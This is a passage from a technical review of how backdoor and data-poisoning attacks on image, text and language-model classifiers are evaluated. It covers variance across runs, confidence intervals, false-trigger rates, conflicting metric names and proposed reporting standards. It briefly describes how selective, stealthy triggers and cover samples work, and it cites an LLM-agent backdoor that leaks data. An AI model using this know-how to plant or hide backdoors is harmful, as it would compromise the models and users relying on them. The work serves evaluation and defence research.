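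In one experiment by Souri and colleagues, success rates varied much more between runs than sampling error on the test images could explain. They made 24 independent runs, each with a random pair of classes and a random patch as the trigger. The average success rate was 82.05%, with a standard error of 5.80 points. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 24 gives the standard deviation across individual runs, about 28 points. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so sampling error on the images contributes at most about 1.2 points.

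Using ten times as many test images would have reduced the standard error by less than 0.01 points, while testing all 90 class pairs once would have cut it to about 3 points.

Few individual runs also have rates close to the average. The main experiment had a mean of 85.27%, so if three quarters of the trials reached 95%, the rest averaged 56% at most. A list of the individual rates would show this spread, while "85.27% ± 5.90" suggests that they cluster around 85%.

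It is harder to say how much of the 28 points comes from the classes rather than from training, because both changed in every run. The patch probably contributed little, since the standard error was nearly the same when every run used one fixed patch. Souri and colleagues attribute the differences to the classes, noting that some contain large objects that dominate the picture even with the trigger on it. That explanation is plausible, but their design can't confirm it.

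The same attack appears twice in *Sleeper Agent*, with the same share of poisoned images and the same limit on how much each image may change:

| Architecture | Main experiment | Comparison with other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85.27% ± 5.90 | 78.84% |
| MobileNetV2 | 72.92% ± 6.09 | 75.96% |
| VGG11 | 75.15% ± 5.40 | 86.60% |

ResNet-18 looks the most vulnerable in one column and VGG11 in the other. The most likely reason is that each column uses a different sample of class pairs, so neither column supports a ranking of the architectures.

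Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, later reran the attack with only 50 poisoned images and got 29.11%, against 24.71% ± 4.10 in the original. Chance would produce a gap of about that size. Their own attack scored 47.71%, but they report no spread for either result. If both have standard errors near 4.10, the 18.6-point improvement is about three times the standard error of the difference. That is fairly convincing, though a 5-point improvement would not be.

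Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per experiment, randomly choosing one of ten trained models, a test image and the classes for each trial. This gives a fair average over all three kinds of variation. But their standard error formula treats each trial as a success or failure, so a rate of 50% could mean that the attack works half the time on every pair or always on half the pairs. They chose 100 trials as a compromise with the amount of computation needed for retraining, and used 25 for their most computationally demanding test.

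To separate the effect of the class pair from variation between training runs, an evaluator has to train several models for each pair. Three runs on each of ten pairs would take 30 models. If the success rates for one pair are 96%, 97% and 95%, and for another 71%, 69% and 73%, the gap comes from the classes. If the rates for one pair are 97%, 60% and 88%, training is unstable and a single model gives a poor estimate for that pair.

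Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, used ten target classes and three random seeds, a suitable design for an all-to-one attack. However, they describe averaging over both, so readers can't tell whether the target class or the seed mattered more.

None of the four backdoor studies that vary the class pair reports how the false-trigger rate changes between pairs. Yang and colleagues' malware results suggest that it can change a lot, since success on other malware ranged from 8.7% to 66.3% depending on the protected family. Evaluators should therefore record both the attack success rate and the false-trigger rate for each repetition. A pair with high success may also have high false triggering, and averaging the two rates separately would hide that.

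### How many test images are enough

Although more images can't make up for too few pairs, each individual rate still needs enough of them. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. The Wilson interval is a good choice for rates near 0% or 100%. With an observed rate p, n images and z = 1.96, its two ends are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

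The simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails in the cases that matter most for backdoors. For 58 successes in 60 it gives an upper end of 101%, and for no false triggers in 60 it gives an interval of zero width. Schwarzschild and colleagues take a safe but very cautious approach to the second problem. They use p = 0.5 in the standard error whenever there are fewer than five successes or failures, so they report results such as 1.00% ± 5.00.

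A source-restricted ASR counts only source-class images, so its denominator can be much smaller than the test set. GTSRB has 12,630 test images, an average of 294 per class, but class sizes range from 60 to 750. An all-to-one attack that targets the largest class has 11,880 images in its denominator, while a backdoor whose source is one of the smallest classes has only 60. At the same success rate, the uncertainty in the ASR is about 14 times larger for the source-restricted backdoor.

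For each class size, the table's last column gives the highest false-trigger rate that would still have at least a 5% chance of producing no false triggers.

| Images in the class | Successes | 95% Wilson interval | Highest plausible FTR after no false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (smallest GTSRB classes) | 58 | 88.6% to 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 270 (GTSRB stop signs) | 262 | 94.3% to 98.5% | 1.1% |
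| 750 (largest GTSRB class) | 728 | 95.6% to 98.1% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 (running example) | 970 | 95.7% to 97.9% | 0.3% |

All four success rates are about 97%, but when the rate is measured on 60 images, the true rate could be below 90%. The last column is a bigger problem for claims that a trigger is inert, because a trigger that redirects none of 60 test images could still redirect one image in twenty.

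If no events occur in n images, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the false-trigger rate is below 1% therefore requires about 300 images with no false triggers, and showing that it is below 0.1% requires about 3,000. Measuring a success rate near 97% to within 2 points requires about 280 source images, and measuring it to within 1 point requires about 1,120.

The steganography attack's 92.59% success rate on GTSRB stop signs matches 250 successes on the 270 stop signs in the test set. This gives an interval of 88.8% to 95.2%, so the sample is too small to justify the four digits the paper reports.

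These calculations assume that the images are independent. An attack tends to succeed or fail on all photographs of the same sign, so they provide less information than the same number of photographs of different signs. Rotated or cropped copies of existing images have the same drawback. If a class is too small, holding back more of its images before training or choosing a larger source class is better.

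### The worst of many classes

Small classes also tend to inflate the worst class's reported false-trigger rate. Their measured rates are noisy, and the highest of many noisy rates is usually too high because it tends to come from a class whose sample contained unusually many false triggers by chance.

Suppose a classifier has 41 non-source classes with 60 test images each, and the true false-trigger rate is 2% in every class. The highest measured rate among those classes will average about 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. With eight non-source classes of 1,000 images each and the same true rate, the highest measured rate would average less than 3%.

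When class sizes differ, the smallest classes are the most likely to have the worst measured rates by chance, because their rates vary most. A high rate based on only a few false triggers, such as four in 60 images, should prompt another test. In the running example, class 5 has 260 false triggers in 1,000 images, with an interval of 23.4% to 28.8%, which a true rate of 2% can't explain.

The cleanest remedy is to find the worst class with one set of images and measure its rate with another. The second rate isn't biased by the selection, so it is a fair estimate for that class. Splitting 60 images in half leaves only 30 for each step, so fresh images are better if the evaluator can get them.

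The same bias affects the best and worst pairs. If the steganography attack's 68.22% came from a single training run, a repeat would probably give a somewhat higher rate, because the lowest of 90 results is likely to be low partly by chance. The bias strengthens Gu and colleagues' result on digits, because the worst of their 90 pairs had an error of only 0.09%, and a repeat would probably give a lower one.

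## Comparing results from different papers

A published success rate depends on the inputs the evaluator counted, the number of classes in the model and the class pairs tested. Papers differ on all of these, so two rates of 70% can describe very different attacks. A reader can usually work out some of these choices, and can sometimes convert the rate into one comparable to another paper's.

### Reading a published table

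Before comparing a rate with one from elsewhere, a reader should look for six things:

1. The payload. Which classes did the attacker want to redirect, and to which label? The labels on the poisoned training images usually answer this better than the name of the attack.
2. The denominator. Does the rate cover source-class inputs, all inputs outside the target class, or every triggered input?
3. The target class. If the text doesn't say whether target-class inputs count, other figures in the same table may. With K equal classes and an accurate model, a rate that counts them can't fall much below 1/K, so any clearly lower figure shows that the authors left them out.
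4. The non-source test. Did anyone put the trigger on inputs from other classes, and did they count only the target label or every error?
5. The number of classes and, if possible, their sizes.
6. The number of class pairs and training runs, and whether a ± figure is a standard deviation or a standard error.

The figures can then be converted if only one unknown is left. A pooled success rate combines the attack success rate (ASR) and the false-trigger rate (FTR), so a reader who has the pooled rate and either the ASR or the FTR can calculate the other. To convert a rate measured over all inputs, the reader also needs the share of target-class inputs that keep their label, which is usually close to 100%. A reader can't calculate the rates for individual classes from their average, or use a total error rate to work out how many errors were target labels.

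Suppose a paper on a ten-class model with one source class gives a pooled rate of 15.2% and an FTR of 5.0%. With one source class and equal class sizes,

ASR = (K − 1) × pooled rate − (K − 2) × FTR

which gives 9 × 15.2% − 8 × 5.0% = 96.8%. The true figure in the running example is 97.0%, and the difference comes from rounding.

The formula multiplies rounding errors along with the rates. If both rates are rounded to one decimal place, the calculated ASR can be off by up to 0.85 points with ten classes, about 4 points with 43 and nearly 100 points with a thousand. Calculating the pooled rate from the ASR and FTR doesn't have this problem.

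If the paper gives only the pooled rate of 15.2%, the conversion fails, because very different attacks produce the same number:

| Attack | Success on the source class | Success on each of the other eight classes | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-restricted, as in the running example | 97% | 5% on average | 15.2% |
| Weak all-to-one | 15.2% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Trigger that fails only on the source class | 0% | 17.1% | 15.2% |

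The pooled rate limits the average for the other eight classes to between 4.6% and 17.1%, but it is compatible with any success rate on the source class.

### Two source-restricted attacks on traffic signs

*CASSOCK* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) compares three new source-restricted attacks with a baseline that uses poisoned images and cover samples in the ordinary way. On the GTSRB traffic signs, the baseline had an ASR of 93.44% and a "false positive rate" of 15.1%. The paper defines its false positive rate as the share of triggered non-source samples that receive the target label, so it is an FTR.

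Tang and colleagues reported 98.0% and 4.7% for the same kind of attack on the same dataset, in their run with the most cover samples. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | *CASSOCK* baseline | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 5% of the source class, or about 46 in a class of average size | 2% of the whole training set, or about 780 |
| Cover samples | About 46 or about 1,870, depending on how one reads the text | 1% of the whole training set, or about 390 |
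| Errors counted on other classes | Target label only | Target label or any wrong label |
| Clean accuracy | 95.6% | 96.5% |

Differences in measurement can't explain the gap between 15.1% and 4.7%. Tang and colleagues may have counted other wrong labels or target-class images in their 4.7%, but removing either would lower that figure and widen the gap.

The 15.1% doesn't seem to include target-class images. Counting them would make the rate at least about 2.4% on GTSRB and 11.1% on CIFAR-10, but one of the new attacks in *CASSOCK* scored 1.9% on GTSRB and another scored 1.5% on CIFAR-10, apparently under the same protocol.

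The number of cover samples could explain much of the gap, but Wang, Gao and colleagues describe these samples ambiguously. In one passage, they say they modify as many non-source samples as source samples, which would be about 46 cover samples, or 0.12% of the training set. When Tang and colleagues used 0.1%, they found 12.1% of triggered images misclassified, not far from 15.1%.

The algorithm in the same paper instead takes a percentage of all the images outside the source and target classes. At 5%, that is about 1,870 cover samples, nearly five times as many as Tang and colleagues used. If the experiments followed the algorithm, a shortage of cover samples could not explain the higher FTR. The paper describes its 5% rates as aligned with SCAn, the defence that Tang and colleagues proposed, but this doesn't establish which images the 5% was a share of, since the rates in their run were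 shares of the whole training set.

The similar clean accuracies suggest that neither model was worse at classifying signs. A reader can't separate the effects of the poisoned images, the cover samples, the trigger, the network and the class pairs, because every run in one paper differs from every run in the other in more than one respect. *CASSOCK* reports the average of six runs with randomly chosen classes but not the spread, so an unlucky set of pairs could also have contributed to the difference.

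It is also unclear how Wang, Gao and colleagues got enough source-class images for their tests. They say they used 2,000 triggered source samples, 2,000 triggered non-source samples and 4,000 clean samples, with one source class per attack. But the largest class in the test set has only 1,135 images in MNIST, 1,000 in CIFAR-10 and 750 in GTSRB. Even with the training images added, the average GTSRB class has only about 1,200.

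They may have added up the samples from all six runs, which would give about 333 per run, close to the average GTSRB test class size of 294. They may also have used some images more than once, or tested on images from the training set. Using training images would be the most serious problem, because a model may respond to them more reliably, which would make the 93.44% too high.

For one run, the 95% interval around 93.44% would be about ±1.1 points with 2,000 different images and about ±2.8 points with 294. The uncertainty about the number of images therefore affects the precision of the ASR, but even the wider margin is small compared with the 10-point gap in false triggering.

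### One source class or any source class

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) reported attack success rates (ASR) for two payloads in a classifier of 20 ImageNet classes. The ASR was 69.3 ± 14.8% with a single source class and 30.7 ± 6.3% when the trigger was meant to work on images from any class. Several other things changed along with the payload, so the payload alone may not explain the difference.

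The poisoned images look like ordinary images of the target class, but the network's internal features for them resemble those of source images with the trigger. Both attacks seem to have used 400 poisoned images, which had to represent one source class in the first attack and 19 in the second, or about 21 images per class. Saha and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a small set of images can't easily represent so many different sources. The lower rate in the second attack therefore partly reflects the fixed number of poisoned images, and using more might have narrowed the gap.

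The two rates also average over different numbers of classes. Each class had only 50 validation images, so a single-source rate is based on 50 images, while a rate for all 19 non-target classes is based on 950. Averaging over 19 classes smooths out the differences between them, so the smaller ± figure doesn't mean that the second attack was more consistent.

The clean accuracies reported with the two results are not comparable either, because the 84.3% for the single-source attack is accuracy on the source class, while the 88.5% for the other attack is accuracy for the whole model.

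Saha and colleagues compare the 30.7% with a chance level of 5%, the rate for random guessing among 20 classes. A trained classifier with 88.5% accuracy and errors spread evenly over the wrong labels would give the target label to only about 0.6% of clean images from other classes. The comparison with 5% therefore understates the attack's effect, unless the trigger itself causes many errors in a clean model.

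The single-source trigger was not tested on the other 18 non-target classes, so its success rate pooled over all non-target classes could be anywhere from 3.6%, if it never worked on those 18, to 98.4%, if it always did. The other attack's reported rate is already pooled, because every class except the target is a source. Without that test, we can't put both results on the same scale or tell whether the single-source attack was source-restricted in practice.

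Other experiments in the same paper show how much a rate can change without a change of payload. All three of these attacks had a single source class and 400 poisoned images:

| Number of classes | Success on the source class |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% |
| 20 | 69.3% |
| 1,000 | 36.0% |

The two-class figure is 100% minus the accuracy on triggered source images, because with only two classes every error receives the target label. These tests also used different amounts of clean training data, so the number of classes may not explain the whole decline. In the thousand-class model, increasing the number of poisoned images from 400 to 1,000 raised the rate to 63.4%.

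The 36.0% figure for one source among a thousand classes is only about five points higher than the 30.7% figure for any source among 20. A reader who found these figures in different papers might conclude that the payload hardly matters.

### A comparison that leaves out LOTUS

*Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* compares its all-to-one attack with four others but leaves the LOTUS attack out of the main comparison. The stated reason is that a LOTUS trigger works only on certain subsets of the victim class, so the success rates are not directly comparable. Measurements in the original LOTUS paper support this decision.

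Cheng, Tao and colleagues, in *LOTUS* (2024), divided the source class into four groups of images, or partitions, and gave each its own trigger. They measured three rates:

- "ASR" is the success rate when source images carry the trigger for their own partition. It ranged from 89.00% to 96.50%.
- "ASR-other" is the success rate when source images carry the wrong trigger or a combination of triggers. Its averages were all below 7%.
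- "ASR-other-label" is the success rate when images from other classes carry the trigger for the partition they would fall into. It ranged from 11.23% to 19.67%.

The usual ASR for a source-restricted backdoor puts one trigger on every source-class image. Cheng and colleagues report enough detail for one CIFAR-10 model to calculate it, assuming that the partitions are equal in size:

| Trigger | Success on its own partition | Average on the other three partitions | Success on the whole source class |
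|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.4% | 17.3% | 36.1% |
| 2 | 93.1% | 15.3% | 34.8% |
| 3 | 90.4% | 5.0% | 26.4% |
| 4 | 90.0% | 18.9% | 36.7% |

LOTUS has an ASR of about 91% on this model by its own definition and an average ASR of about 33% by the usual one. The lower figure is expected, because each trigger is supposed to work on only a quarter of the class.

The average for unwanted activation within the source class also depends on which trigger combinations it includes. Four triggers give 15 possible combinations, one of which is correct for each partition. Of the other 14, three are single triggers and 11 combine several. In this model, wrong single triggers succeeded 14.15% of the time on average and 26.9% in the worst case, while the multi-trigger combinations almost never worked, so the average over all 14 is 3.04%. The 14.15% average is the relevant figure for how a partition responds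 to another partition's trigger.

It is unclear whether the rate Cheng and colleagues report for images from other classes includes the target class. They define the group as every class except the victim class, which taken literally includes the target class. If target images were included, the 14.37% reported on CIFAR-10 would correspond to an FTR of only about 3.7%, because correctly labelled target images would account for most of the successes. On CIFAR-100, the same correction would only reduce 11.23% to about 10.3%. Unlike in *CASSOCK*, none of the reported rates is low enough to rule out that target images were included.

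With the right trigger for each image, the pooled rate for LOTUS on CIFAR-10 would be about 14% or 23%, depending on the answer. The long-tailed attack averages 96.24% in one set of tests on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10. Listing these rates in one column would make LOTUS look like a failure for not doing what it was designed to avoid. Leaving LOTUS out of the main comparison was reasonable, but the comparison therefore can't show how well LOTUS handles imbalanced data.

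Cheng and colleagues also used only one class pair per dataset, with the first class as the source and the last as the target.

### Names with several meanings

Two papers may use the same name for rates that measure different things, or the same abbreviation for different attacks. *CASSOCK* uses "SSBA" for source-specific backdoor attack, while other work uses it for sample-specific backdoor attack, where the trigger varies by input. Cheng and colleagues list an attack of this second type as "ISSBA", with the extra letter standing for "invisible".

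"False positive rate" (FPR) is more troublesome because its meaning varies. In its introduction, *CASSOCK* uses the term for people whose ordinary glasses resemble the trigger, but the FPR in its results covers non-source samples with the real trigger. *SoK* lists FPR among the measures of detectors, where it normally means the share of harmless inputs or models that are wrongly flagged. Readers can easily confuse the attack's FPR with the detector's in a paper that tests an attack against detectors. The table of defence results in *CASSOCK* gives detection rates but no false-alarm rates for clean models, and the FPR reported elsewhere in the paper can't be used in their place.

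*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) uses FPR for the rate at which a language model's backdoor activates on ordinary queries without the trigger. With 5,000 such queries per setting, the rate was 0.3% or lower for triggers of two or more words. This rate is not an FTR because it was measured on clean inputs.

"False trigger rate" has at least three meanings. Miah and colleagues use it for non-source inputs with the trigger, as this reference does. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) proposed a "false triggered rate" for text classifiers, which measures how often texts containing only part of the trigger activate the backdoor. This can happen by accident if the trigger is a whole sentence, because part of that sentence may occur in normal writing.

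*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang et al., 2025) studies systems that find objects in video. The trigger is an arrangement of objects, such as a person holding an umbrella overhead, and the backdoor makes the system mislabel or miss the person. The false trigger rate is the share of frames without the arrangement that still set off the attack.

Across two models and two attack types, the average rate of false triggering ranged from 0.47% to 3.92%. The 3.92% is the average of three videos' rates, which were 0.78%, 0.00% and 10.99%. Zhao and colleagues found that the failures in the last video came from frames that almost met the trigger condition. An evaluator could therefore raise or lower the rate by including more or fewer such frames in the test. That video also had only 817 frames without the trigger, less than 14 seconds at 60 frames per second, so many of them must have been nearly identical.

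Some papers report familiar measures under less common names. *BFClass* (2021), a paper on defending text classifiers, uses a "label flip rate", which is the share of texts from outside the target class that the model reclassifies as the target class when someone inserts a given word. This is the same as the ASR for an all-to-one attack and the pooled rate for a source-restricted attack.

*Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (2026) studies models that describe how objects in an image relate to each other. Its "false activation recall" measures how often the attacker's chosen relation appears on clean images for the attacked object pairs. The paper subtracts this rate from the attack's success rate. An evaluator of a classifier backdoor might similarly subtract the target-label rate on clean source images.

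| Name | Where it appears | Inputs tested | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | *CASSOCK* | Non-source images with the trigger | Target label |
| False positive rate | *SoK* | Harmless inputs or models | Alarm from a detector |
| False positive rate | *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* | Ordinary queries without the trigger | Backdoor activation |
| False trigger rate | Miah and colleagues | Non-source inputs with the trigger | Target label |
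| False triggered rate | Yang, Lin and colleagues | Texts with part of the trigger | Backdoor activation |
| False trigger rate | Zhao and colleagues | Video frames that don't meet the trigger condition | Backdoor activation |
| False activation recall | *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation* | Clean images | Attacker's chosen relation |
| Label flip rate | *BFClass* | Texts from outside the target class, with an inserted word | Target label |

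Only the first and fourth rows are false-trigger rates in the sense needed for a source-restricted classifier.

### Judging a defence

*SoK* reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Of those at AI conferences, about 65% report ASR and 48% report clean accuracy. At security conferences, the shares are about 80% and 39%. So at most about 48% of the AI papers and 39% of the security papers report both figures, and both are needed because a defence that lowers the ASR by ruining the classifier is useless. A missing ASR isn't always a fault, since a method that only flags suspicious models or inputs may report its detection rate instead.

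The review criticizes inconsistent names and new metrics introduced without a clear reason, because they make results hard to reproduce or compare. But it doesn't record, for each paper, which source classes the evaluators tested or whether they counted target-class inputs, so readers can't tell from it how many of the reported success rates have the same denominator.

The denominator can change the verdict on a defence. Consider an invented ten-class model with one source class and a backdoor that spreads to other classes:

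| | Source class | Other eight non-target classes | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 99% | 52% | 57.2% |
| After the defence | 97% | 3% | 13.4% |

The drop in the pooled rate overstates the defence's success. The rate falls by more than three quarters, mostly because the defence removes false triggering, while attack success on the source class falls by only two points. This leaves the attacker with a more selective backdoor than before.

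A fixed pass mark makes the problem worse. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) highlights results below 20% in its table of defences. That is reasonable for the attacks it studies, in which every class is a source. But if someone applied the same mark to the pooled rate of a source-restricted attack, the running example would pass at 15.2% without any defence.

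Detectors can have the same weakness. One method in *BFClass* treats a word as a trigger if its label flip rate is around 90%. In a ten-class text classifier, a trigger like the one in the running example would have a rate of 15.2%, so the method would miss it. Riaz and Yu argue more generally that the focus on attacks with a high ASR has influenced how researchers design and evaluate defences.

These differences may matter less when a paper tests every attack on the same data, with the same class pairs and the same way of counting. Its ranking may still be right even if the rates wouldn't carry over to another setting. Saha and colleagues compared their attack with a version of *BadNets* on two-class models, using four different numbers of poisoned images, and the success rates never differed by more than five points. This is good evidence that the two attacks performed similarly in this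 setting, although the success rate for their own attack was far lower with a thousand classes.

Cheng and colleagues likewise rebuilt seven other attacks with the same source and target class as LOTUS. After further training on clean data, LOTUS kept an ASR of 46.90%, compared with 22.86% for the best of the others. The test covers one class pair on one type of network, but it is still a better basis for ranking the attacks than figures gathered from eight separate papers.

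A shared protocol preserves the ranking only if the denominator suits the payload, however. The four attacks in *CASSOCK* show what can happen if it doesn't. The last column below converts their GTSRB results into pooled rates, assuming equal class sizes:

| Attack | ASR | FTR | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.44% | 15.1% | 17.0% |
| CASSOCK-Cont | 94.58% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| CASSOCK-Trans | 95.92% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
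| CASSOCK-Comp | 96.21% | 1.9% | 4.1% |

Ranking the attacks by pooled rate instead of ASR exactly reverses their order. The baseline ranks first by pooled rate because it causes the most false triggering, even though every attack went through the same test.

The ranking of defences may also change with the payload. Wang, Tian and colleagues tested six defences on CIFAR-10 attacks in which a single trigger sends different groups of classes to different targets. With one target, all six reduced the ASR from 97.4% to 12.1% or less. With two targets, fine-pruning left it at 79.3%, and three of the other five defences did better. With ten targets, fine-pruning reduced it to 5.8%, while none of the others got it below 72%. The experiments didn't include a source-restricted payload, so they don't show which of the six would work best against one.

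## What to report so that others can recompute the result

Much of the guesswork in comparing published backdoors comes from percentages printed without the counts behind them. Six items would remove most of it, and an evaluator who has run the tests already has nearly all of them:

1. The payload, written as a rule for every class, including those that keep their labels.
2. The source, target and non-source classes by name, along with the classes that supplied cover samples, if known.
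3. The counts behind every rate, such as 970/1,000 next to 97.0%.
4. The clean and triggered confusion matrices of the backdoored model.
5. The same two matrices for a reference model trained without poisoned samples.
6. The number of class pairs and training runs, how the evaluator chose the pairs, and a separate result for each run.

Image counts take very little space to report. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* uses one footnote to state that the success rate for a group of backdoors is measured on all 9,000 test images from the nine classes other than the target.

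The last item matters because a single run can mislead. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained the image-warping attack from *WaNet* on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds, and its ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. For three other attacks, the ASR varied by less than half a percentage point. The paper's main results use one run per setting, so readers can't tell from them that the 98.5% reported for the warping attack is less stable across seeds than the rates for the other three.

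### The running example filled in

The first table describes the test and gives clean accuracy.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Payload | Class 3 to label 7; every other class keeps its own label |
| Non-source classes | 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 |
| Test images | 10,000, with 1,000 per class, each tested with and without the trigger |
| Clean accuracy, all classes | 9,260/10,000 (reference model: 9,300/10,000) |
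| Clean accuracy, source class | 860/1,000 (reference model: 900/1,000) |
| Repetition | One class pair, one backdoored model, one reference model |

The second is the number of images that received label 7. All the numbers are invented, and a few cells, such as the reference model's results on non-source images, are new here.

| True class | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger | Reference, no trigger | Reference, trigger |
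|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (class 3) | 10/1,000 | 970/1,000 | 10/1,000 | 30/1,000 |
| All eight non-source classes | 40/8,000 | 400/8,000 | 40/8,000 | 100/8,000 |
| Worst non-source class (class 5) | 12/1,000 | 260/1,000 | 12/1,000 | 30/1,000 |
| Target (class 7) | 960/1,000 | 990/1,000 | 960/1,000 | 965/1,000 |

A reader can compute the ASR, the false-trigger rate, the pooled rate (1,370/9,000) and the all-input rate (2,360/10,000) from the second table, whichever rate the authors preferred. The reference columns also show that a clean model gives label 7 to only 30 of the class 5 images, so the trigger pattern alone explains little of the problem with class 5.

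Even the full matrices don't link the two predictions for the same image. In this example, 845 of the 860 source images that were correct without the trigger switched to label 7 with it. From the matrices, a reader would know only that 860 of the 1,000 images were correct and that 970 switched, so the overlap could be anything from 830 to 860, and the success rate on correctly classified images anything from 96.5% to 100%.

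Readers can recompute every correction for ordinary errors from a data file with one line per test image. Each line needs the image's identifier, its true class and four predictions, one for each column of the second table. For this example, the file would have 10,000 short lines.

### Tasks with a thousand classes

A confusion matrix for a thousand classes has a million cells, and the minimum report needs four of them. The data file is still manageable, at 50,000 lines for a test set with 50 images per class. The paper itself can print three extracts:

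- The row for each source class, limited to the labels that the model actually assigned.
- The target column, summarised by how many classes had each number of false triggers.
- The ten worst non-source classes, with counts and the reference model's results for the same classes.

One sentence can summarize the target column, such as "950 of the 998 non-source classes had no false triggers, 40 had one or two, and eight had more." This shows whether false triggering is widespread or confined to a few classes.

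If there are hundreds of source classes, their rows can go in the data file too. The paper should then list the source classes with the lowest attack success, because a trigger that fails on some of its source classes departs from the payload as much as one that works on the wrong classes.

### What ASR minus FTR hides

Combining the two trigger results into one number by subtracting the FTR from the ASR loses information. The running example scores 97.0 − 5.0 = 92 points. An attack that works equally well on all classes scores zero, however strong it is, and so does a trigger that never works.

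The difference between the attack success rate and the false-trigger rate does measure selectivity, but very different backdoors can get the same score. A backdoor that redirects 60% of source inputs and no others scores 60 points, and so does one that redirects every source input and 40% of the rest. Two published results are similarly close. The baseline attack of Wang, Gao and colleagues on traffic signs, with 93.44% attack success and 15.1% false triggering, scores 78.3 points, while the face recogniser trained with 30 cover samples, with 80.1% and 0.8%, scores 79.3. The first attack succeeds more often, but it also triggers on about one in seven non-source signs.

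A more general score is ASR − λ × FTR, where λ is the weight of a false trigger relative to a success. Plain subtraction sets λ to 1, which ties the 60%/0% and 100%/40% backdoors. The first ranks higher if λ is above 1 and lower if it is below 1. No value of λ is neutral, because people measure backdoors for different purposes.

For an attacker who wants to avoid notice, the cost depends on how often the trigger turns up on non-source inputs. If it appears on R of them for every source input, the share of activations that are unwanted is

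R × FTR / (R × FTR + ASR)

In the running example's test set, R is 8 and the share is 400/1,370, or 29%. If the trigger were a common object and R were 100, the share would be 84%. If only the attacker can apply the trigger, R is close to zero and false triggers barely matter. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) deals with triggers that other people may happen to wear, so it treats restricting the attack to the source class as necessary for stealth.

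A defender searching for the backdoor might welcome false triggers, which would make λ negative. When Tang and colleagues plotted a model's internal features in two dimensions, triggered images were separate from ordinary target-class images under a source-agnostic backdoor but mixed with them under a source-restricted one. A backdoor that also triggers on other classes may therefore be easier to find. It can also be harder to describe, because a single-source attack with many false triggers is difficult to tell from an attack with several sources, as Xiang and colleagues note. A defender who is running the system rather than inspecting it also has to count false triggers as harm.

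A researcher testing how narrow a backdoor can be cares mostly about the FTR and needs the ASR mainly to show that the backdoor works. The FTR of the worst class probably matters more here than the average. In the running example, using class 5's FTR of 26% instead of the 5.0% average lowers the score from 92 points to 71.

Tajalli and colleagues faced the same choice with measures of stealth and advise against standardising on one score, partly because attackers could optimise for it. Another reason is that a composite ranking was less stable in their data. When they dropped attacks with an ASR below 80% and ranked the rest again, the old and new orders correlated at 0.56 for the composite ranking and at least 0.76 for rankings on each kind of measure separately. A paper that reports ASR minus FTR should also report both rates.

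### Published reporting templates

Tajalli and colleagues published the most detailed recent template in October 2026. They ask authors to state the threat model, the poisoning rate, clean accuracy and the ASR, and to give evidence of stealth in the input image, the model's internal features and its parameters. They also ask authors to report effectiveness and stealth together, so that nobody presents a failed attack as a stealthy one.

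In their experiments on Imagenette, a ten-class image set, an attack that slightly coarsens an image's colours had an ASR of 73.6% with 5% of the training data poisoned. The separation between triggered and clean images in the model's features was 1.34 on their scale. With 0.3% poisoned, the separation fell to 0.040, but the ASR was only 1.02%, so the small separation is not evidence of a stealthy attack. Similarly, a trigger that does nothing has an FTR near zero, so a low FTR is evidence of selectivity only when the ASR is high.

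The template doesn't include separate source-class and non-source results. Tajalli and colleagues tested only all-to-one attacks, which have no non-source classes. One of their measures groups poisoned images by original class, but it compares internal features rather than predictions, and then averages over the groups. Their code stores predictions and original labels, so a reader could probably sort the results by class.

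*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recommends publishing clean performance and ASR across several trigger strengths, poisoning rates and physical transformations, which would show how fragile an attack is. However, it doesn't recommend a breakdown by class, and its ASR formula covers the whole test set, including the target class. Applied literally to the running example, the formula gives an ASR of 23.6%.

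*SoK*, the review of 183 defence papers, shares three authors with *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. It recommends that every paper release its code, as about 80% of the reviewed papers do, and that authors report how a defence affects a model with no backdoor. That model is the defence equivalent of a reference model. Neither recommendation includes reporting source and non-source rates.

An author could therefore follow all of this advice when testing a source-restricted backdoor and never mention the FTR. Miah and colleagues' table for their source-restricted attack improves on all of these templates by giving the FTR beside the ASR, but it lacks counts and per-class results. It also needs a definition of "false trigger rate", because Zhao and colleagues use that term in a different sense.

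Papers on detectors offer a precedent for reporting counts. *HalluProbe* (2026), on backdoors in vision-language models, gives the true and false positives and negatives for every detection result. Each setting has 24 poisoned and 24 clean models, so readers can see that one misjudged model changes a rate by about four percentage points.

### Checks a reviewer can make

When a paper gives only percentages, a reviewer can still test whether they are possible, because a rate measured on n inputs must equal a whole number divided by n, apart from rounding. Miah and colleagues' main table of defences, which covers CIFAR10-DVS, shows how much this check can reveal. The test set has 1,000 recordings if they used the usual split, or 900 without the target class. Latency, Jitter and Rate are their own triggers, and the other three come from earlier work. The pruning results are for the stronger of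 two settings they tried.
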